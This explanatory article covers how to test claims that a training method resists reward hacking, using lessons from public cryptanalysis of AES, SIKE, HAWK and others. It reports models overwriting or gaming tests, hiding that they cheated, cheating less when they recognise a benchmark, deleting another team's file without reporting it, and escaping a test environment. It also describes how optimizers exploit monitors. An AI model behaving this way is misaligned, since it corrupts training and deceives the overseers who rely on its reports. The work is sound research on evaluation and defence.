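# How to stress-test claims that a training method resists reward hacking

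## Reward hacking and the claims made against it

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model in training earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to teach language models to write code, solve mathematics problems and carry out long tasks with software tools. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent it. A resistance claim is the claim that such a method keeps a model from learning to hack its reward. These claims are hard to test because they are predictions about what training will produce, often in the presence of flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

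### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and sampling from them, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that maps inputs to outputs. In each training cycle, the policy samples several answers to a problem, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The optimizer is this whole process of sampling and updating, and it responds only to the score, regardless of how the answer got it.

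That score is a proxy reward because it stands in for something the developer cannot measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes three common sources of proxy rewards: a reward model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, another AI model acting as judge, and a program such as a suite of software tests. All three give equal scores to answers that differ in ways the developer cares about; for example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same score. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually goes with better work, but strong optimization pushes the policy toward unusual answers for which this no longer holds.

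Most of the experiments in later sections use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. Suppose the policy writes four programs and two of them pass the tests, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives "advantages" of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the first two programs more likely and the other two less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero.

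Many training setups also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the average, over answers y that π writes to a problem x, of

log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

and training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the price. Suppose the starting model gave a certain answer one time in a hundred and the trained policy always gives it. The divergence is then log 100, about 4.6. With β at 0.1 the move costs 0.46, which is less than the 1 point that a passing answer earns.

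### What counts as a hack

The standard old example of reward hacking is a boat in a racing game that sped in circles collecting powerups instead of completing the race (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

The current counterpart is a coding model that replaces the tests that grade it. A developer gives the model faulty code and rewards it if a suite of tests passes afterwards. The model can fix the code or, if it has permission to write to the test files, overwrite them with tests that always pass. The known hacks listed in Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) include changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and exiting early with a success signal. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model's written reasoning during training, which includes the line "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

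GRPO strongly reinforces a successful hack on hard problems. If three honest attempts fail and a fourth passes by overwriting the tests, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The advantages are then −0.58 for each honest attempt and +1.73 for the hack, so the update reinforces only the hack.

In this example, the loophole is write access to the test files. A loophole is any flaw in an environment or reward that lets a model score without doing the task, and the hack rate is the share of a model's responses that exploit one. To detect hacking, a developer needs a true score, which is a separate measure of whether the model did the task, kept out of training. Hidden tests can supply one, though they are not always the best detector. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming problems in which agents can easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. They tried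 hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in borderline cases. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts a behavior as hacking only if it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Under that rule, a model that overwrites the tests for a problem it could never have solved is not hacking, because its true reward was zero either way. The broader definition, high reward without doing the task, does include this case.

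The true score should be compared with a loophole-free baseline, which is the same model trained the same way on the same task with the loophole closed. For example, a policy might pass 95% of its visible tests but really solve 30% of the problems, a gap of 65 points. If the baseline solves 40%, hacking reduced the model's real ability by only 10 points. The other 55 points are apparent successes that training without the loophole would not have produced.

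### How often current models hack

Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a TechRadar story of 6 December, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The numbers are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. The rates below are shares of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

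| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

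The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's table, but their cheating rates differed on another set of tasks. In November, peralice (2026) reported rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In one environment with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognizable test partly reflects the model's ability to recognize tests.

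Measured rates of reward hacking can vary more between benchmarks than between models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 recorded runs that had passed their tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects, they confirmed hacking on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate for Fable 5 was only 1.5%. Many of the hacks involved reading the reference solution in the project's version history, which only some tasks expose. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their rates as descriptive and warn against reading them as a fixed property of a model.

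In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least, at 20.8%. Five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 points. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

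Models seem to hack much more often on harder problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts in scientific reasoning, reports hack rates of 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on frontier problems. The easy set used a different group of models, the strongest available, so some of that rise may come from the models. But Gui's experiment also suggests that difficulty matters. Gui gave models hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with later versions of the code removed. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The sandbox blocked these attempts.

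Teammates' behavior also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on teams of agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

### Claims about models and claims about methods

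A resistance claim is a claim about a training method, such as "Training this way prevents hacking." It predicts what will happen when someone uses the method to train a model in an environment with a loophole and keeps rewarding whatever scores well. "GPT-6.2 Astra hacks less than its rivals" is instead a claim about a model, and it needs different evidence. A tester can check it by running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, on some tasks and counting how often it hacks.

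A low hack rate in a finished model is weak evidence for any particular method, because developers change many things between releases, including how many loopholes the training environments contain. Luo and colleagues mention that the developers of MiMo-V2.6, a Chinese model, send a dedicated hacking agent through their training environments to look for leaks, and that DeepSeek restricts the files and network addresses its agents can reach in training. Gui argues that models learned to hunt for answers in training environments that leaked them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence for it is the behavior of finished models. If Gui is right, a model may have a low hack rate because its training environments had few loopholes, not because its training method resisted hacking.

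A fair test changes only the method. The tester trains the same starting model on the same task with the loophole open, both with and without the method, and adds the loophole-free baseline. Each version should be trained several times with different random seeds, because one run may sample a hack that another never does.

Closing loopholes is worth doing, and Rogero finds general agreement that it reduces hacking, but it does not eliminate it. Luo and colleagues describe repairs that blocked a recorded exploit but left the same protected information reachable by another route. They also cite an audit of 1,968 benchmark tasks that found 16% hackable from the task description alone. A training method that resists hacking would be valuable because it would protect against the loopholes that developers miss.

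The proposed methods differ in the part of training they change, which is also the part an attacker will study first.

- Some change the reward. The developer can combine several reward models, replace them with tests or rules, or deduct points when a monitor, a classifier or model that flags suspected hacking, raises an alarm.
- Others limit the optimization. The KL penalty does this, and so does stopping training early.
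- Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt. The developer tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that a hack counts as following instructions, and removes the permission afterwards. The hope is to limit what the model learns from its hacks more than to reduce their number.
- Gradient routing changes which parameters learn. It directs the updates from suspect examples into one part of the network, which the developer can later switch off.

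### What a false claim costs

Developers who trust a false claim that a method resists reward hacking see no reason to spend money on searching for loopholes, maintaining a true score or reading suspicious runs, all of which they would keep doing if they knew the method offered no protection. Undetected hacks continue to earn reward, and each update makes them more likely. Meanwhile the proxy reward rises, which looks like progress. In the SWE-bench Pro comparison by Luo and colleagues, 36 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 passed involved a confirmed hack, which could not be detected from the pass marks alone.

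Reward hacking can also cause harm outside the training task. Models that learn to hack in training can begin to misbehave in other ways, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, apparently looking for a way to cheat on their test.

Errors in a reward can also pass from one model to the next. Rogero retells OpenAI's account of a reward model that was supposed to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality and happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT picked up the habit. Code that passes its tests only because it recognizes the test inputs is harder to spot than talk of goblins, and a developer who trusts the training method has little reason to check for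 it before fine-tuning the next model on that code.

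## How cryptographic claims are attacked in public

Cryptographers have more than a century of experience with claims that are easy to make and hard to check. A broken cipher encrypts and decrypts messages as well as a secure one, so its users don't notice when someone else is reading their messages. Cryptographers therefore publish each scheme in full, say exactly what would count as breaking it, and let other people try for years before anyone relies on it. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a scheme has to come from withstanding that scrutiny.

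### The attacker knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must stay secure even after the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a short secret that users can replace, has to stay hidden. This matters because enemies capture machines and bribe clerks, and an army that can change its keys overnight needs years to change its machines.

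The chip maker NXP ignored this principle by keeping the cipher secret in the Mifare Classic, a card that many public transport systems used for tickets. In 2007 researchers worked out the cipher, partly by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. Within months, others could recover a card's keys in seconds.

A policy in training never sees a description of its monitor, but it produces many thousands of answers, and the optimizer reinforces any hacks the monitor misses. A defence that works only until an answer exploits a flaw in it is as fragile as the Mifare cipher, which was broken after researchers reverse-engineered its secret design. A fair test of a training method therefore gives the attacker the full design from the start.

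A designer's failure to break their own cipher is weak evidence that it is secure. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, remarked in 1998 that anyone, amateur or expert, can design a cipher they cannot break themselves. Similarly, a laboratory that attacks its own training method and finds no hack has only weak evidence that the method works.

### AES and the safety margin

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, came out of an open contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked the world's cryptographers to attack them. Many of these cryptographers had entered their own ciphers, so they had a reason to attack their rivals' thoroughly. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented its candidate, Magenta, at the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found an attack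 the same day. Nearly 200 cryptographers came to the second conference, in Rome in March 1999 (Dworkin, 1999). The winner was Rijndael, a Belgian design, and NIST took almost five years to get from the first announcement to the published standard.

Analysts could not break most of the candidates outright, so they needed a finer measure. AES scrambles a block of data by repeating one operation, called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Analysts attack versions with fewer rounds, and the cipher's safety margin is the number of rounds it has beyond the longest version they can break. NIST judged Rijndael's margin adequate and those of three other finalists high. It also warned that, when time is limited, such comparisons work against the ciphers that attract the most attention.

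In July 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on seven of the ten rounds, which its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found almost entirely by itself. The threat model, meaning the statement of what an attacker knows, can do and must achieve, is generous. The attacker may choose messages and see their encryptions under one unknown key, and wins by recovering the key. (Cryptographers write such rules down as formal games.) The new attack speeds up one from 2013, which works like this:

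1. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages.
2. The attacker builds a table of the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce. Only a tiny fraction of all conceivable patterns can occur.
3. The attacker guesses the nine bytes of key material needed to strip the outer rounds off the real data, computes the resulting pattern and looks it up in the table.
4. A wrong guess almost never produces a pattern in the table. A match therefore reveals part of the key, and the rest follows cheaply.

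In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini report that the model improved the attack by finding, for each pattern, a fingerprint that does not depend on one of the nine bytes. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes enough extra work to cancel the saving, so the model also had to find shortcuts. The running time fell from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which is a speedup of roughly 200 to 800 times.

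The new attack does not endanger AES. At a billion encryptions per second, step 1 alone would take more than a quadrillion years, and the attack needs as much data as the old one. It also covers only seven of the ten rounds. The best single-key attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 steps, so Nasr and Carlini checked it in pieces. They proved that the fingerprint has the property they needed, timed the main components, and ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model had worked for about a week, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was correct. One day after the announcement, academic cryptographers submitted their own improvement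 of the same 2013 attack. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also exploit the algebra inside AES's substitution step. They find it surprising that nobody had examined the use of such well-studied algebra in attacks of this type.

An attack can become far more practical without breaking more rounds. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports a 13-round attack that takes under an hour on a desktop computer.

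Safety margins give users a warning before a cipher fails. Most tests of training methods provide no such warning, because testers report only whether hacking appeared. They could weaken the method in steps, for example by using a less capable monitor each time, and record the step at which hacking begins.

### SIKE, HAWK and the question of who has looked

NIST opened another contest in 2016 for public-key schemes that would withstand quantum computers. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. One candidate, SIKE, used elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. Each party takes a secret walk from a public starting curve to another curve and publishes the curve it reached. Each also publishes where its walk sends certain fixed points, so that the two parties can combine their walks and arrive at the same place.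 Recovering the walk from this information seemed infeasible.

On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of the contest. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest proposed security level in about an hour, on one core of an ordinary processor. Larger keys would not have helped much, because the attack's running time grows slowly with key size. The attack uses a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to exploit the extra published points. SIKE had survived almost five years of public review, but most of the reviewers did not know this theorem. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said afterwards that cryptographers do not understand much of the deep mathematics in the published literature.

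HAWK, a digital signature scheme, fell in a later NIST contest. It had reached the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). HAWK disguises a simple lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is the transformation that undoes the disguise.

The way to attack HAWK was public for more than a year. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) reported in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the lattice could reduce the problem to one of half the size. They knew of no such symmetry and concluded that HAWK's security was unaffected. In September 2025, Pulles presented the result at NIST's conference (Pulles, 2025, *Hawk*).

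Claude Mythos Preview found a suitable symmetry. It took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify the attack, and the researcher directing the model was not a specialist in lattices. The model worked as a team of agents, and one agent had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The attack used only known mathematical tools. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates the work needed to attack the two full-size versions below. The HAWK-256 figures come from Anthropic's announcement and use a different unit of work.

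| Version | Cost of recovering a key before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The full-size versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but its designers had also published HAWK-256, a small version intended as a target. Anthropic released code that breaks it. The code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026), and then signs a message that NIST's reference software accepts, to prove that the attack worked. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

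Léo Ducas, one of the scheme's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The model therefore contributed a last step that people were close to taking rather than a new theory, but that step was enough to end the scheme's candidacy.

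The HAWK and AES attacks came from the same model and company on the same day, but the HAWK attack was far easier to check. HAWK's designers had supplied a target small enough to break, so anyone with a large server could test the attack in an afternoon. Developers of a training method could likewise supply a small model, an environment with a known loophole and a true score, so that everyone could see whether an attack had succeeded.

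AI models make it easier to find out whether a cryptographic scheme has survived only because few people tried to break it. In July researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions released CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News reports that five AI models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. Where AI agents can attack training methods in the same way, a method's years of survival before such tools existed will be weaker evidence that it resists reward hacking.

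### A hard problem with easy cases

Designers often defend a scheme by pointing to a hard problem that resembles it. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman did so in 1978 with one of the first public-key systems. They pointed to the knapsack, or subset-sum, problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method solves every case efficiently.

Some cases are easy, though. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. You can find which of them add up to 23 by repeatedly taking the largest number that fits, which gives 14 (leaving 9), 7 (leaving 2) and 2. Merkle and Hellman started from an easy list and disguised it. Suppose the owner of the key multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 31. The list becomes 3, 20, 26, 21, and the owner publishes it.

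To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 50. To an eavesdropper, recovering the bits looks like a general knapsack problem. The owner multiplies 50 by 11, which reverses the multiplication by 17, and divides by 31 to get a remainder of 23. The owner then uses the easy list to recover the bits from 23.

In real use the lists were much longer, and breaking the system seemed hopeless for an eavesdropper. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could do it. Adi Shamir collected the money in 1982 by showing how to use the public list alone to find a multiplier and a divisor that turn it back into an easy list. Merkle then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that repeated the disguise many times, and Ernest Brickell broke it in 1984.

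Shamir's attack solved the disguised easy lists, which were the only ones the system used, and left the general knapsack problem as hard as before. The argument for a training method can fail in the same way. Even if the evidence shows that models rarely find loopholes across a broad range of environments, a loophole may be easy to find in the environment where a developer will use the method.

### Treating a hash function as perfect

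Other arguments are careful proofs about an idealized version of the scheme. Many concern hash functions, public programs that turn a file of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. A good hash function has output that looks random. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed a convenient way to reason about schemes that use one. The proof replaces the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary box that answers each new question with a fresh random string and repeats that answer if asked again. Designers prove the scheme secure with the box, then use a real hash function in its place.

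In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this last step can fail completely by constructing a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. In simplified form, the construction adds one rule to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs the message as a computer program, with the message itself as input, and reveals the secret key if the output matches the hash of the message.

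With a random oracle, the rule is harmless. Any given program's output is fixed, while the oracle's answer is random, so they match with probability 1 in 2^256. An attacker who tries 2^80 messages has only a 1 in 2^176 chance of success. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the function's code as the message. The program then outputs the hash of the message, so the signer hands over the key.

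Many practitioners were unmoved, because no sensible designer would include such a rule. For decades, the only known failures were in schemes researchers had designed to fail. Real schemes with random-oracle proofs held up well, so using the method remained a reasonable bet.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a failure in a type of proof system that people use in practice. It involves the Fiat–Shamir method from 1986. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and must then answer a random challenge from a verifier. A cheating prover can answer only a few of the possible challenges, so a random one almost always exposes the cheating. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the verifier by using a hash of the prover's earlier messages as the challenge. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check, which is useful for blockchains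 and other applications.

The proof system they attacked certifies that a program, run on some input, produced a particular output. The cheating prover chooses a program that contains a copy of the hash function. The program can therefore compute the coming challenge as it runs and set its internal values so that a false claim passes it. The attack works for every hash function. The researchers also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before but lets the prover falsely certify any output. The attack needs a program powerful enough to compute the hash, so designers can block this form of it by limiting the programs they accept.

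Research on reward hacking makes a similar idealization when it models a monitor or reward model as correct apart from random errors. Real errors follow patterns, and an optimizer training against a specific monitor can find an answer that exploits that monitor's mistakes and repeat it, as the cheating prover's program does with the hash.

### Flawed proofs and false assumptions

A published proof may be wrong. OCB2, which Rogaway published in 2004 with a security proof, is a method for encrypting a message and attaching a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. The international standards body ISO adopted OCB2 in 2009. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who sees the encryption of one well-chosen message can forge another message that the receiver will accept. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack to read encrypted messages.

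OCB2's security proof treated the scheme as a combination of two simpler encryption operations and used a general result about them. That result holds only if an attacker can never obtain both operations under the same internal setting, but the way OCB2 handled the final block of a message let an attacker obtain both. The general result was correct, and so were the proofs for two sister schemes, OCB1 and OCB3. For 14 years, readers missed that OCB2 did not meet this condition. ISO removed OCB2 from the standard.

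Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions. In October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the most widely used assumptions in theoretical computer science, turned out to be false. The hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition lists up to three switch settings and is met if at least one of them is used. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, even the best algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst cases, for some fixed number c above zero.

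OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own. Both give algorithms that, for every such c, run in less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the OpenAI result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers found simpler versions within days. Many published theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm exists for this problem." Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard.

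Readers of a proof that a training method prevents reward hacking should check both whether the proof applies to the method as the developer runs it and whether anyone has tried to refute its assumptions.

### Attacks that stay secret

Cryptographers disagree about how many of their own assumptions will survive AI. Pimpale (2026) writes in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematics that AI might overturn. The cryptographer Matthew Green has been pessimistic about ciphers such as AES as well. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, has more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. Six weeks later, in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) ranked public-key schemes as the most exposed because they have a clean mathematical structure, while ciphers like AES are deliberately messy. Among public-key schemes,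 Schneier considered the new lattice-based ones easier targets than those from the 1970s, which mathematicians have studied for much longer.

Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattices for everyone to examine on 30 November, the same day Schneier published that ranking. The results included a new quantum attack on some highly structured lattices. Goldwasser, whose company sells encryption products, writes that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use and does not improve on the known attacks by ordinary computers.

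On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had informed the US government and plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

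Outsiders cannot check any of this. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and he would not identify the algorithms. Confirmation from a competent agency is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than code that anyone can run. Other cryptographers also cannot yet test whether related schemes share the weakness.

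The companies have a good reason for secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the secrecy of designs and does not oblige anyone to publish an attack on a system that millions of people still depend on. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosure in such cases but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries may make the same discoveries. Anthropic could publish a working attack on HAWK without putting users at risk because nobody had deployed the scheme. Attacks on a training method will also seldom need to stay secret if researchers make them before developers rely on the method.

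## A testable definition of resistance to reward hacking

Cryptographers could agree quickly that the attack on HAWK had succeeded because they had already agreed on what counts as breaking a signature scheme. Developers of training methods have not agreed on what counts as resisting reward hacking. "This method prevents reward hacking" could mean that the model hacked less often than before, or that no amount of training would teach it to hack. Cryptographers avoid this vagueness by defining security as a game with fixed rules, and much of that game also applies to training.

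### The chosen-plaintext game

A cipher can be insecure even if nobody can recover its key. Bellare and Rogaway's textbook chapter *Symmetric Encryption* gives the example of an investor who sends a broker an encrypted string of bits, one for each stock, where 1 means buy and 0 means sell. An eavesdropper who works out only the first bit learns something valuable without recovering the key or the rest of the message. Nobody could list every such leak, so the standard definition of security uses one task that any leak would make easier, which is to tell which of two messages the sender encrypted.

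Cryptographers call this game indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. It goes as follows:

1. A referee picks a secret key at random and flips a coin to choose "left" or "right".
2. The attacker, who knows how the cipher works but not the key or the coin, submits two messages of equal length.
3. The referee encrypts the left or the right message, according to the coin, and returns the result.
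4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as the budget allows, choosing each pair after seeing the earlier results. The referee never flips the coin again.
5. The attacker answers "left" or "right".

Blind guessing is correct half the time, so the attacker gets credit only for doing better than that. The attacker's advantage is

Pr(answers "right" when the coin says right) − Pr(answers "right" when the coin says left)

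A blind guesser has an advantage of 0 and an attacker who is always correct has an advantage of 1. Being correct 75% of the time gives an advantage of 0.5.

ECB mode, an old way to use a cipher, cuts a message into blocks and encrypts each block separately with the same key. An attacker can beat it with a single query in which the left message is a block of zeros followed by a block of ones, and the right message is two blocks of zeros. If the two encrypted blocks are identical, the answer is "right". This attack is always correct, even if the underlying cipher is AES. In practice, if a missile base only ever receives the orders "fire" and "don't fire", an eavesdropper who sees one launch can recognize the order next time. Bellare and Rogaway prove that any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way loses the game within two queries.

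Cryptographers require, separately from security, that the receiver can decrypt the message. Without this requirement, a "cipher" that replaced every message with a string of zeros would count as perfectly secure, since its output reveals nothing to anyone.

### Budgets and reductions

An attacker with unlimited time can try every key, so a security claim must specify limits on the attacker's resources. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) define a scheme's advantage as the largest advantage any attacker can reach with a stated running time, number of queries and amount of encrypted text. This approach, known as concrete security, counts queries separately from computing time because an attacker usually finds it harder to obtain real encryptions than to run more calculations.

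Counter mode, a better way to use AES, shows what such a claim looks like. The sender picks a random starting number, encrypts that number and the ones after it, and combines the resulting random-looking bits with the message. For σ blocks of data, Bellare and Rogaway prove that

advantage against counter mode ≤ advantage against AES + 0.5 σ² / 2^128

where "advantage against AES" means success in telling AES from a random function. The last term covers the chance that two messages use some of the same numbers. For about a terabyte of data, σ is 2^36. If the best attack on AES is the best generic one, the whole bound is less than 1 in 2^55. At 2^64 blocks the bound rises above 1 and guarantees nothing.

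The proof is a reduction, meaning it turns any attack on counter mode into an attack on AES. Suppose you have a program that wins the game against counter mode, and a box that contains either AES with a secret key or a random function. To find out which, you run the program and play the referee, using the box to encrypt its messages. If the box contains a random function, the encrypted messages reveal nothing unless the numbers overlap, so the program does little better than guessing. If the program does much better than that, the box contains AES. Anyone who could break counter mode could therefore tell AES from a random function, which nobody knows how to do with a practical amount of computation.

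### Why almost every proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

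In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. The table compares three policies under two incomplete proxies.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts attic and bedroom |
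|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1. The other proxy is unhackable for these policies because it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two of them. It ties the first two, which the definition allows.

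Even this second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, for a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Another cleans the whole house one day in six and does nothing on the other days. Its average true reward is 0.5 and its average proxy reward is about 0.33. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

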